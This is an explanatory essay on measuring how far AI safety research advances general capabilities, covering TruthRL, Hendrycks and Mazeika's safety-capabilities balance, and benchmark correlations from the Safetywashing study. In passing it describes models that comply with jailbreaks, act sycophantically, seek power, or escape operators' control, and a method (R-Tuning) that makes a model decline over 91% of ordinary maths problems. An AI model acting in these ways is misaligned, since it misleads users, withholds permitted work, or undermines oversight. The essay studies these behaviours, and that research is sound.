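# Measuring how far individual AI safety results advance general capabilities

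## What a capability externality is and what could be measured

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to do harm, for instance by lying, helping with a crime or escaping their operators' control. Some of that work also makes the systems better at ordinary tasks. Researchers call this side effect a capability externality, after the economists' word for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a deal. It is still unclear whether anyone can measure it for a single piece of research soon enough to be useful, partly because those who have tried have often measured different things.

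*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a safety method can also improve capabilities. It aimed to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make something up when they don't know an answer. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and "I don't know" earned nothing, so admitting ignorance scored better on average than guessing wildly. The team tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and gave it retrieved documents to read before it answered. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, hallucinations fell from 54.1% of answers to 18.8%, as intended. But right answers also rose, from 37.7% to 44.4%, and accuracy on school maths problems, which were not part of the training, rose from 83.0%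 to 84.6%.

In that set-up, a method for making a model more truthful also made it more accurate at everything the team tested, and every AI developer wants accuracy anyway. But the effect is less reliable than it looks. The maths gain is small enough to be luck. Without the retrieved documents, Llama's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a similar model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost a point even with them. In those runs, the whole benefit came from the models learning to say "I don't know". Most of the benefit came from this even in the run where accuracy rose, since hallucinations fell by about 35 points, of which roughly 29 became "I don't know" and fewer than 7 became right answers.

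A safety method can also reduce a model's general capabilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. Wei and colleagues ran the same maths test on a rival method, R-Tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it cannot answer. The resulting model declined 91.3% of the maths problems and got 2.4% right.

### General capabilities, safety metrics and "more than by default"

The phrase "capabilities externalities" comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers who want to reduce the most extreme risks from AI. General capabilities, as the paper uses the term, include a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its ability to make a series of decisions in typical environments. The word "typical" matters because a theorem shows that no learning method beats the rest across every task that can be defined mathematically.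 In practice, people estimate general capabilities from a collection of standard tests.

A capability externality is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety work, usually work aimed at improving a safety metric. A safety metric is a number that stands for one safety property, such as the hallucination rate or the share of jailbreaks (requests worded to get a model to break its own rules) that a model resists.

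Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that greater capability can both reduce and increase risk. A more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misdirects it or loses control of it. A researcher who raises a safety metric and general capabilities together has therefore not clearly improved safety, which they illustrate with three imaginary models, A, B and C.

They use truthfulness as an example, and their analysis fits the 2025 experiment rather well. They argue that truthfulness mixes accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty (whether it reports what it believes). Accuracy is plainly a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. In the Llama run, the extra right answers are gains in accuracy, while the new "I don't know" answers are much closer to calibration.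 A single truthfulness score combines the two.

This advice builds on an older idea. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial value would probably never be fully effective, and that for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. Because people have some influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order, he proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He called this differential technological development. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack. For biotechnology, he wanted governments to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered developments that help attack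 and defence equally to be roughly neutral for security. Oddly, given how the idea later developed, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it might help with all the other dangers.

Twenty years later Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea within AI itself. They wrote that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call the result differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that disproportionately help a system's safety properties. This version is harder to apply than Bostrom's because safety and capability are properties of the same model, and one change to its training can affect both. By contrast, a vaccine and a biological weapon are separate objects, so a government can fund one without the other. In ordinary computing too, as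 Ren and colleagues point out, people can usually tell a faster system from a more secure one.

The "default" is also hard to establish because it can't be observed. Suppose a safety score rises from 60 to 70 over a year in which larger models alone would have raised it to 68. Differential progress is then 2 points, not 10, but the 68 has to be estimated. Much of the work on measuring externalities is about how to estimate such defaults.

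### Benchmarks, post-training and rank correlation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different models' scores can be compared. Two capability benchmarks appear often in this literature: MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, the school maths problems from the truthfulness experiment. Safety benchmarks have a similar format. TruthfulQA, for example, consists of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

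Developers first pre-train a language model, which means training it to predict huge amounts of text. This is by far the most expensive stage. All later training is called post-training, and it consists of shorter rounds that shape how the model behaves, such as teaching it to follow instructions or to refuse certain requests. The truthfulness method is post-training, and so are most of the safety methods whose side effects anyone has measured. The effects of post-training are convenient to measure because a researcher can run the same benchmarks on the model before and after it.

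Rank correlation is a way to ask whether two benchmarks put a group of models in the same order. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Capability score | Safety test 1 | Safety test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Birch | 50 | 45 | 85 |
| Cedar | 60 | 42 | 70 |
| Elm | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Fir | 90 | 61 | 50 |

Begin by replacing every score with its rank, counting up from the lowest. On capability the five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. On safety test 1 they rank 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, since Birch and Cedar have swapped places. Next take the difference between each model's two ranks, square it and add up the squares. Here that gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. The usual formula, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman, turns this sum into a number between −1 and 1:

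ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. With five models the bottom line is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The more capable models are also, almost without exception, the ones that do better on this safety test. On safety test 2 the ranks run 4, 5, 3, 2, 1, the squared differences add up to 38, and ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. There the more capable models do worse. A value near 0 would mean that knowing the capability order says little about the safety order.

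The correlation depends only on the order in which the models rank. If Fir scored 71 on capability instead of 90, the correlation would be the same. This limits the effect of one outlying model, but it also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The correlation is also fragile in small groups. Among five models, one swap between neighbours lowers a perfect 1 to 0.9. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models for their main results. They print their correlations as percentages, so their 81.2% means a correlation of 0.812, not that 81% of a safety score "is" capability.

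### A benchmark, a method and a finding

People say of all sorts of things that they "advance capabilities": a test, a training recipe, a published idea. These need different measurements.

Researchers can measure how a benchmark's scores vary with general capability across many models. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores rise with general capability (correlation 0.81), while resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, falls (−0.67).

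When a safety result is a method, we can measure how applying it changes a single model's capabilities. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* compares a model trained with 5% alignment-focused data to one trained with the same computing power but no such data. The first model scored higher on graduate-level science questions (0.762 against 0.715) and on software repair (0.305 against 0.234). The paper presents these numbers as evidence that alignment training did not reduce capabilities, but taken at face value they also show a capability gain.

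Measuring a finding's capability externality means measuring what it lets other people do later. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The forum essay *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* describes it as an attempt at alignment that ended up improving general capabilities.

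We can infer surprisingly little about the others from an answer about one of these. The truthfulness score from the 2025 experiment includes accuracy as one of its terms, so more capable models should tend to score higher, and a rank correlation across models would probably lead us to classify the score as a measure of capability. But the method raised that score for Llama without documents while accuracy fell slightly, so judging the method by its benchmark would have led to the wrong conclusion that it advanced capabilities. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a particular method can raise both capability and the score on a benchmark unrelated to capability.

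Findings are even harder to measure, because many have no "before" and "after" model to compare. A paper that explains how part of a network works may not immediately change any model's scores, but it may still help a developer decide what to build next. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* separates two meanings of "dual-use". Nuclear technology is dual-use in the familiar sense because it can power a city or a bomb. A result can also be dual-use in a "tech tree" sense, named after the charts of inventions in strategy games, if it is a prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. Whether those technologies are built depends on what other people do, so no test of the original model can show whether they will be.

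These measurements also take different amounts of work. Calculating a benchmark's correlation requires scores from dozens of existing models but no new training. Testing a method requires measuring one model twice and making a fair comparison. Measuring a finding's effect would require knowing what the field would have done without it, and even a decent guess may take years.

### Why the question has become practical

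Until recently, the people asking how far a safety result would advance general capabilities were researchers choosing their next project, or their funders, and they had weeks to think about it. That is changing because AI agents now do some of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that were set to invent post-training methods against deception, jailbreaks and similar failures, and reports that they produce "far more methods than a human could inspect by rerunning them".

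If people cannot inspect every method, they need a way to choose which to look at first, and the obvious candidate is a score that a computer can assign to each one. Relying on such scores may put safety research at a disadvantage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that automation could speed up capabilities research more than safety research because safety is harder to measure.

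How much this matters depends on which of two opposite worries is more convincing. One is that safety work speeds up the dangerous capabilities it is supposed to guard against. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an essay by an AI researcher, argues that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning that they bring powerful AI closer. It reasons that companies want AI that does what they ask, so they put any progress towards it into products and internal tools almost at once. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers build the next one faster, and a truthful model will also answer truthfully when someone is using it to build something unsafe. The essay allows that faster progress is sometimes good for safety. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* presents a stronger form of the worry. It argues that the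 weaknesses that make AI poor at alignment research, such as muddled reasoning about questions with no checkable answer, also hold back AI research in general. Fixing them would leave less time for everyone whose work needs calendar time, such as people campaigning for a pause. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter of an online textbook, presents a milder form and tells safety researchers to watch the externalities of their work.

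Some people worry more about excessive caution than about the externality itself. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* complains that almost anything can count as speeding up AI, and that the alignment community is becoming "paralyzed" as a result. Its main example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, which decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. The essay argues that researchers do worse work when they hide it from each other, and that the people building the most powerful systems never see it. It also argues that avoiding every topic with implications for capabilities would mean avoiding the promising ones, since working out how to build an aligned general intelligence involves knowing how to build a general intelligence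 at all.

One reader who replied to that essay rejected blanket rules in either direction and wanted researchers to weigh drawbacks and benefits case by case. The reader already did this when deciding what to publish, but found it "super annoying and stressful" and never knew whether the decisions were right.

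## The safety-capabilities balance

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers systematically measure and report how a method affects general capabilities as well as safety. They called the relation between the two the safety-capabilities balance. Their discussion of it takes only a couple of pages, but it contains three different rules for what counts as a good result, and a method can pass one and fail another.

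### Three models and two measurements

Hendrycks and Mazeika use a chart with a safety metric on one axis and general capabilities on the other. Starting from model A, a researcher can improve the safety score by moving to model B, which is safer but no more capable, or to model C, which is both safer and more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B because C's extra capability could prevent some accidents and make others worse. They also say that C does not improve the balance, but the chart doesn't show whether this is true. It has no line for how much safety usually comes with extra capability, and C could lie above or below such a line.

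Their practical advice is to measure how much the method improves a safety metric, then measure its effect on "correlates of general capabilities", meaning tests on which a good score tends to go with good scores elsewhere. Their examples, from before the chatbot era, are an agent's score at Atari video games and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An especially careful researcher can also report whether the capability change is close to zero.

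They illustrate this with anomaly detection, noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. An image classifier should flag an unfamiliar object rather than confidently labeling it a teapot. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

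When Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this score against ImageNet accuracy, the more accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies. A method for improving capabilities lies on that trend, so the model it produces detects anomalies about as well as its accuracy would predict. A safety method lies above the trend. At 100% accuracy, the trend would reach an AUROC of only about 88%, so improving accuracy alone would not make detection perfect.

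This example suits their argument unusually well because image recognition had a single capability test that nearly everyone accepted, and dozens of ordinary models to draw the trend from.

### Three rules that can disagree

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers "improve a safety-capabilities ratio", and that those who want to be more cautious avoid capability externalities. Their reason is that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. The two suggestions and the reason for them sound similar, but each leads to a different test.

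Let S and C be a model's safety and capability scores before anyone applies the method, and ΔS and ΔC the changes that the method causes. Let D be the safety change we would expect from the capability change alone. If the trend across ordinary models is a straight line with slope b, then D = b × ΔC. The paper has no formulas, but its three suggestions come out roughly like this:

- Ratio rule: (S + ΔS) / (C + ΔC) > S / C
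- Trend rule: ΔS > D
- Strict rule: ΔS > 0 and ΔC ≤ ε, where ε is a small allowance for measurement error

Take an invented model that scores 60 on safety and 50 on capability, so that its ratio is 1.20. Across other models, each extra point of capability comes with half a point of safety (b = 0.5). Four methods have these effects:

| Method | ΔS | ΔC | D | New ratio | Ratio rule | Trend rule | Strict rule |
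|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | 0 | 0 | 1.24 | pass | pass | pass |
| Q | +6 | +8 | +4 | 1.14 | fail | pass | fail |
| R | +13 | +10 | +5 | 1.22 | pass | pass | fail |
| T | −3 | −5 | −2.5 | 1.27 | pass | fail | fail |

Method Q improves safety by 6 points where the trend predicts 4, so it passes the trend rule. It fails the ratio rule because capability grew by 16% and safety by only 10%. The strict rule excludes Method R, which has by far the largest safety gain. Method T makes the model less safe and less capable, yet it has the best ratio of the four.

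"Ratio" could instead mean the safety gain divided by the capability gain, ΔS/ΔC, but this is undefined for method P, because it divides 2 by 0. If P's capability score changed by a tenth of a point on a second run, its ratio would become 20 or −20, depending on the direction of the change. On a test of a thousand questions, a difference that small is noise. The sign can also mislead, because method T, which lowered both safety and capability, gets −3/−5 = +0.6, not far below Q's 0.75.

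Ratios also depend on where a scale starts. Suppose the capability test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing earns 25 points. Many people would rescale it to make guessing worth 0. The original model's 50 then becomes 33.3, and its 60 under method R becomes 46.7. The ratio falls from 1.80 to 1.56, so R fails a rule that it passed before the rescaling, although the model answered the same questions correctly.

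The apparent size of a safety gain also depends on the unit used to measure it. Elsewhere in their paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend counting reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Going from 90% to 99% is a gain of 9 percentage points and going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of 0.9, but each adds one nine. Whether the second gain justifies a given capability gain therefore depends heavily on which unit the researcher picks.

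The trend rule is less affected by these problems. If we stretch either axis and the trend with it, a point above the trend stays above it, although its distance from the trend changes. But the rule needs a trend, which requires scores from many comparable models, and the two-step procedure alone doesn't provide one.

The trend rule also gives odd results where safety gets worse as models improve. Hendrycks and a co-author expect this for power-averseness, a model's tendency to avoid gaining more power than it needs, because seeking power is more useful to a model that is good at it. Suppose each extra point of capability lowers the power-averseness score by half a point. A method that adds 8 points of capability and lowers the power-averseness score by 2 then passes the trend rule, because the expected loss was 4. The resulting model is more capable and more power-seeking, which is progress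 only if those 8 points of capability would have been gained anyway.

The trend rule covers only part of Bostrom's older idea, which was to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones, because a researcher can satisfy the rule while speeding up both. The strict rule at least stops safety researchers from advancing dangerous technologies themselves.

### The x-risk sheet

For findings that have no model to test before and after, Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a questionnaire called an x-risk (existential risk) sheet, which researchers fill in about their own paper. Six of its fifteen questions concern the safety-capabilities balance. Researchers must answer two of the six in writing, explaining how the work improves safety more than it improves capabilities and, playing devil's advocate, how it might hasten general capabilities or the arrival of extreme risks.

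The other four are boxes to tick:

- General tasks: does the work advance tasks that capabilities researchers have usually studied?
- General goals: does it help research towards any of a long list of aims, among them prediction, efficiency, data compression, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and AI that improves itself?
- Correlation with general aptitude: in people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
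- Safety via capabilities: does safety improve along with, or because of, an advance in capabilities?

The question about aptitude uses humans as a stand-in because they are the only general intelligences we know well. Being clever helps people solve logic puzzles but doesn't reliably make them honest, so a researcher working on honesty would probably leave that box empty. A tick is evidence against the work, but the sheet has no scoring system, and its instructions say that no single answer is decisive. The list of general goals is broad enough to include helpfulness and following clear instructions, so much ordinary work on making chatbots behave well would get a tick.

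Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five existing papers, two of which they had helped write. One of those two introduced a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Under devil's advocate, they admit that the team had sped up text generation in a widely used software library, which "contributes to general capabilities research". They left the general-goals box empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. The other was on anomaly detection, which might help with active learning, where a model picks the examples it will learn from. They left the box empty there too, because the two fields had had little to do with each other so far.

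Another sheet covers adversarial training, a method other people invented that trains a model on inputs designed to fool it. The method lowered ordinary accuracy in the original paper, but later research found that it could improve language models. That box also stayed empty on this sheet, because the improvement was "not part of this work" and looked like a one-off.

I find it hard to call any of these decisions wrong.

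Still, in all three cases the people filling in the sheet found a way the paper could improve capabilities, but judged that it didn't matter much.

### The argument for the strict rule

The argument for avoiding capabilities externalities altogether starts from the premise that greater capability can make an AI system safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. For example, an agent that plans further ahead may be more careful about irreversible steps, but it can also pursue harder goals. So Hendrycks and Mazeika don't count a capability gain as a safety gain.

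They add that capabilities research is "obviously not neglected", so safety researchers can leave it to others and use the results when they arrive. But this premise also supports the other side. If so many people are advancing capabilities that a safety researcher's deliberate help would make no difference, then the same researcher's accidental help shouldn't make much difference either.

The argument also depends on there being enough useful safety work without externalities. In a series of forum posts called Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks and a co-author went through the field area by area to show that there is. For each area, they guessed how much general progress would help with the safety problem (the default trend) and how much solving the safety problem would help general progress (the externality).

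The posts report little evidence that models become more honest by default. They identify one risk in honesty research: a good lie detector might make a model more useful by bringing out knowledge it has but doesn't normally show. Power-averseness would reduce capabilities by default, since it limits a model's options. For moral behaviour, the posts recommend training models on lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality, rather than on people's preferences about which summary or film is better. People prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences tends to make models smarter. These are informed judgements, and the posts offer no measurements for most areas.

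Hendrycks later argued that a better ratio of safety to capabilities is the underlying goal but a poor guide for everyday decisions, given the uncertainty, the competition between developers, the large rewards for building superhuman models and researchers' tendency toward motivated reasoning. He borrowed a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, and a decision procedure, which is how people should choose what to do. For example, a driver who wants to avoid hurting anyone may do better to follow the rule "never drive after drinking" than to estimate the danger after each party.

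On this view, someone can agree that method R would be good if its numbers were right and still not want its inventor to decide. The strict rule leaves less to the inventor's judgment because it doesn't use D, and anyone estimating D has some choice in which models to draw the trend from. Hendrycks also thought that a field with many researchers needed an explicit, measurable goal. He acknowledged that he might be unusually risk-averse and that people would not always meet the standard.

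A separate argument for strictness applies even to researchers who estimate everything honestly. In a toy model, aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those years in parallel, but the remaining 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If the powerful AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for those problems, even if it also completes all the parallel work. A safety score would show a huge gain but not the loss. The conclusion depends on some of the work really being that slow, which other alignment researchers doubt.

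### Objections and replies

Some researchers say they must advance capabilities because certain long-term safety problems only appear in more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that existing models offer enough important problems to study, and that others will build the more capable ones. One alignment researcher who rejects the strict rule largely agrees, because much of the apparent value of studying a problem early comes from being the first to get the easy results, which will still be available when better models arrive. The same researcher points out that this justifies delaying work with externalities but not banning it permanently, since a permanent ban would mean never getting those results.

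Another objection is that a careful developer needs to stay ahead of careless ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "highly dubious" that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They add that even then, the money spent on keeping it might do more good in safety research, though they don't estimate how much more. A related defence of faster progress is that the public needs time to adjust. In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* (January 2023), OpenAI's chief executive argues for releasing weak systems early and improving them gradually, so that a very powerful one doesn't arrive all at once.

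*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by Conjecture, an AI company that works on safety, treats this kind of reasoning as dangerous. It also rejects the claim that a capability gain does little harm if someone else would soon have made it. It argues that small early gains have large later effects because progress is exponential, and that the gains would quickly add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way. The post accepts that speeding up progress may sometimes be necessary, but calls for far stronger evidence than people usually offer.

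Simple arithmetic gives more support to the point that gains add up than to the point about early gains. Suppose capabilities double every year, and one finding makes them permanently 1% higher. They then reach any given level about five days sooner (log₂(1.01) of a year), whether the finding comes early or late, as long as it comes before that level is reached. But a hundred such findings multiply capabilities by about 2.7 and bring the date forward by more than 17 months.

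The word "permanently" matters a lot here. If someone else would have made the same finding six months later, and the dangerous level is several years away, the finding doesn't change when that level is reached. The objection is therefore sound for findings that were about to appear anyway, but it is hard to know which ones those are. Hendrycks and Mazeika used the same reasoning to excuse the faster software library.

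The most serious objection to the strict rule is that it excludes the best safety work. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay defending work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, warns against avoiding every problem whose solution would make AI useful. An alignment community that did so might do no engineering at all, and would then struggle to put its own ideas into practice.

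Altman went much further in the interview, saying of capabilities and alignment that "they're almost the same thing". One critic of the strict rule rejected that too. What matters, this critic argued, is how safe AI systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability, and making them smarter sooner does nothing for that. This is essentially the trend rule. But the critic also thought that 10 units of safety with 1 unit of capability were better than 1 unit of safety with none, and proposed judging work by

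safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

where X is the price we put on acceleration. If ΔC stands in for acceleration in the invented example, method P is worth 2 and method R is worth 13 − 10X. R is then the better choice whenever X is below 1.1. The formula looks like the trend rule with X in place of b, but b is something researchers can estimate from data, and X depends on how dangerous they think faster progress is.

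Hendrycks replied that the choice is rarely so stark, because research on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, transparency and honesty mostly does not advance general capabilities. The critic disagreed, particularly about honesty, arguing that companies hesitate to release systems that confidently state falsehoods, so a fix would be worth a lot to them. They disagreed partly because the critic counted anything that makes AI products more valuable as a capability, while Hendrycks counted only general abilities such as reasoning and planning. He accepted that safer products reach the market sooner, but considered the effect very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. A benchmark of general capabilities would not measure this commercial effect.

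There is also a rough calculation against making externalities a major concern. It uses three guesses:

- A, the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers: 1% to 10%
- B, how much a safety researcher who ignores externalities speeds up capabilities, compared with someone working on capabilities directly: 10%
- C, the harm from a month's faster capability progress, compared with the benefit of a month's faster safety progress: 10 times

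Each month of work by the safety field also advances capabilities by A × B months, and each of those months does C times as much harm as a month of safety work does good. The harm is therefore A × B × C times the benefit, or between 1% and 10% of it. Avoiding 30% of the possible safety topics would sacrifice far more of the benefit than that. But if B is 100%, the harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the benefit, and if safety researchers are ten times as good at advancing capabilities as the people trying to advance them, the harm equals or exceeds the benefit.

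None of these numbers comes from data, and the calculation's author expected most of the disagreement to be about B. Even a reliable figure for B would be an average over the whole field. If most safety findings add nothing to capabilities and a few add a great deal, the average could be low and those few could still do serious harm. Researchers would have to measure findings individually to identify them.

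## How closely safety benchmarks track general capability

Language models have no capability test as widely accepted as ImageNet accuracy was for image classifiers, and the ranking of two models can easily change between a general-knowledge exam and a set of maths problems. Ren and colleagues therefore combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score per model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark follows that score. The results indicate which safety scores were likely to rise anyway as models got better, but they don't evaluate any particular method.

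### From a table of results to one correlation

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. These five models and three benchmarks are invented:

| Model | Exam | Maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 10 | 75 |
| Birch | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Cedar | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Elm | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Fir | 80 | 90 | 85 |

The first step is to normalise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The maths scores average 50 and have a standard deviation of 28.3, so Fir's 90 becomes (90 − 50)/28.3 = 1.41. The common sense scores only run from 70 to 90, but the highest, Elm's 90, also becomes 1.41. Without this step, the maths test would dominate the result because its scores are further apart.

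Principal component analysis then gives each benchmark a weight. Each model gets a total, which is the sum of its normalised scores multiplied by their weights. The weights are the ones that make these totals vary as much as possible between models, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. This set of weights is the first principal component. Here the weights are 0.62 for the exam, 0.57 for maths and 0.54 for common sense. The exam has the largest weight because its scores correlate most strongly with those of the other two.

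A model's capabilities score is its weighted total:

capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ (weight of benchmark j × normalised score of model i on benchmark j)

Ren and colleagues write this as (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the normalised table and PC₁ is the list of weights. Ash's score is 0.62 × (−1.41) + 0.57 × (−1.41) + 0.54 × (−0.71) = −2.06. A score of 0 is the average of these five models, so adding a sixth would shift every model's score.

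Each normalised column has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1, so the table's total variance is 3. The five capabilities scores have a variance of 2.54, or 85% of the total. This percentage measures how well one number summarises the table. It would have been 33% if the three benchmarks had been completely uncorrelated.

If a safety benchmark counts how many jailbreak attacks succeed, a high number is bad, so Ren and colleagues would reverse the score to make higher mean safer.

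| Model | Capabilities score | Attacks that succeed | Attacks resisted | Capability rank | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | −2.06 | 30% | 70% | 1 | 4 |
| Birch | −1.20 | 20% | 80% | 2 | 5 |
| Cedar | −0.40 | 45% | 55% | 3 | 2 |
| Elm | 1.61 | 40% | 60% | 4 | 3 |
| Fir | 2.06 | 60% | 40% | 5 | 1 |

The differences between the two ranks are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 4, and their squares add up to 36. Spearman's formula then gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 36)/120 = −0.8. This is the benchmark's capabilities correlation:

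capabilities correlation = Spearman correlation, across models, of (capabilities score, safety score)

In the example, the more capable models resist fewer attacks.

Ren and colleagues repeated the last step with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in place of the capabilities score. Where no figure had been published, they estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. By this formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The compute correlation is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the choice of capability benchmarks.

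### The models and the yardsticks

The study covered 27 base models, which had only been pre-trained, and 26 chat models, which had also been post-trained. All were open models from families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon, with between half a billion and 180 billion parameters. The twelve capability benchmarks included MMLU, GSM8K, harder competition maths, medical exam questions and several tests of common sense.

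Ren and colleagues analysed base and chat models separately. The first principal component captured 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. With twelve unrelated benchmarks, it would have captured about 8%, so a single number summarises each model's scores well. Among base models, the capabilities score also has a 96.5% correlation with training compute, so ranking them by compute would give nearly the same order.

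A correlation is hard to interpret by itself, so the paper offers comparisons. The maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. Among the chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low.

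### What rises with capability and what doesn't

The table gives their main results for chat models, in percent. A positive figure means that models with greater capability or more training compute score as safer on the benchmark.

| Area | Benchmark | What a good score requires | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | good answers in short conversations, as graded by an AI | 78.7 | 79.8 |
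| | Chatbot Arena | winning users' votes against another anonymous model | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Ethics | ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| | MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| | Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2 | 34.2 |
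| | CrowS-Pairs | not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous part | not guessing from stereotypes when facts are missing | −37.3 | −17.5 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| | QuALITY | answering questions about long passages | 88.8 | 91.6 |
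| Adversarial robustness | ANLI | judging what follows from a text, on questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| | Human jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests in disguises that people wrote | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| | TAP | the same, with disguises that another AI wrote | −42.8 | −22.5 |
| | GCG | the same, with a string of characters that an algorithm optimised | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, biology | not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |
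| | WMDP, chemistry | not knowing facts useful for chemical weapons | −81.1 | −83.0 |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | not knowing facts useful for cyberattacks | −86.0 | −85.7 |

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves. GPQA and QuALITY belong to that area only because researchers have used their questions in such experiments. Their scores measure whether a model answers the questions correctly, so their high correlations with general capability are unsurprising. The weapons-knowledge results are also unsurprising, because a model that knows more biology usually knows more dangerous biology, which the scoring counts as less safe.

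TruthfulQA and ETHICS are more awkward cases, because many people have used them as evidence about a model's honesty or values. Both track the capabilities score more closely than GSM8K and three of the other eleven benchmarks in it do. QuALITY tracks it more closely than ten of the twelve. From these numbers alone, a reader would probably guess that all three were capability tests.

The jailbreak results depend heavily on the kind of model. The correlations run from −28.4% to −42.8% among chat models and from −61.5% to −79.2% among base models. Base models have not been trained to refuse requests, so a more capable one is probably better at producing the harmful answer. Post-training seems to weaken the correlation considerably for jailbreaks, but it makes almost no difference for sycophancy, where the correlation is −65.6% for base models and −66.8% for chat models.

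Parts of the same benchmark can also correlate quite differently with capability. BBQ asks questions such as which of two people committed a crime. In the ambiguous part, the passage doesn't say, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. This part has a correlation of −37.3% with capability. In the other part, the passage contains the answer, so the test mostly measures reading comprehension, and the correlation is 76.8%. BBQ includes this second part for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models, which Ren and colleagues criticise. In ETHICS, the questions on duties have a correlation of 38.8% and those on utilitarian judgements 75.0%. For calibration, changing only the scoring formula can move a benchmark from one end of the scale to the other.

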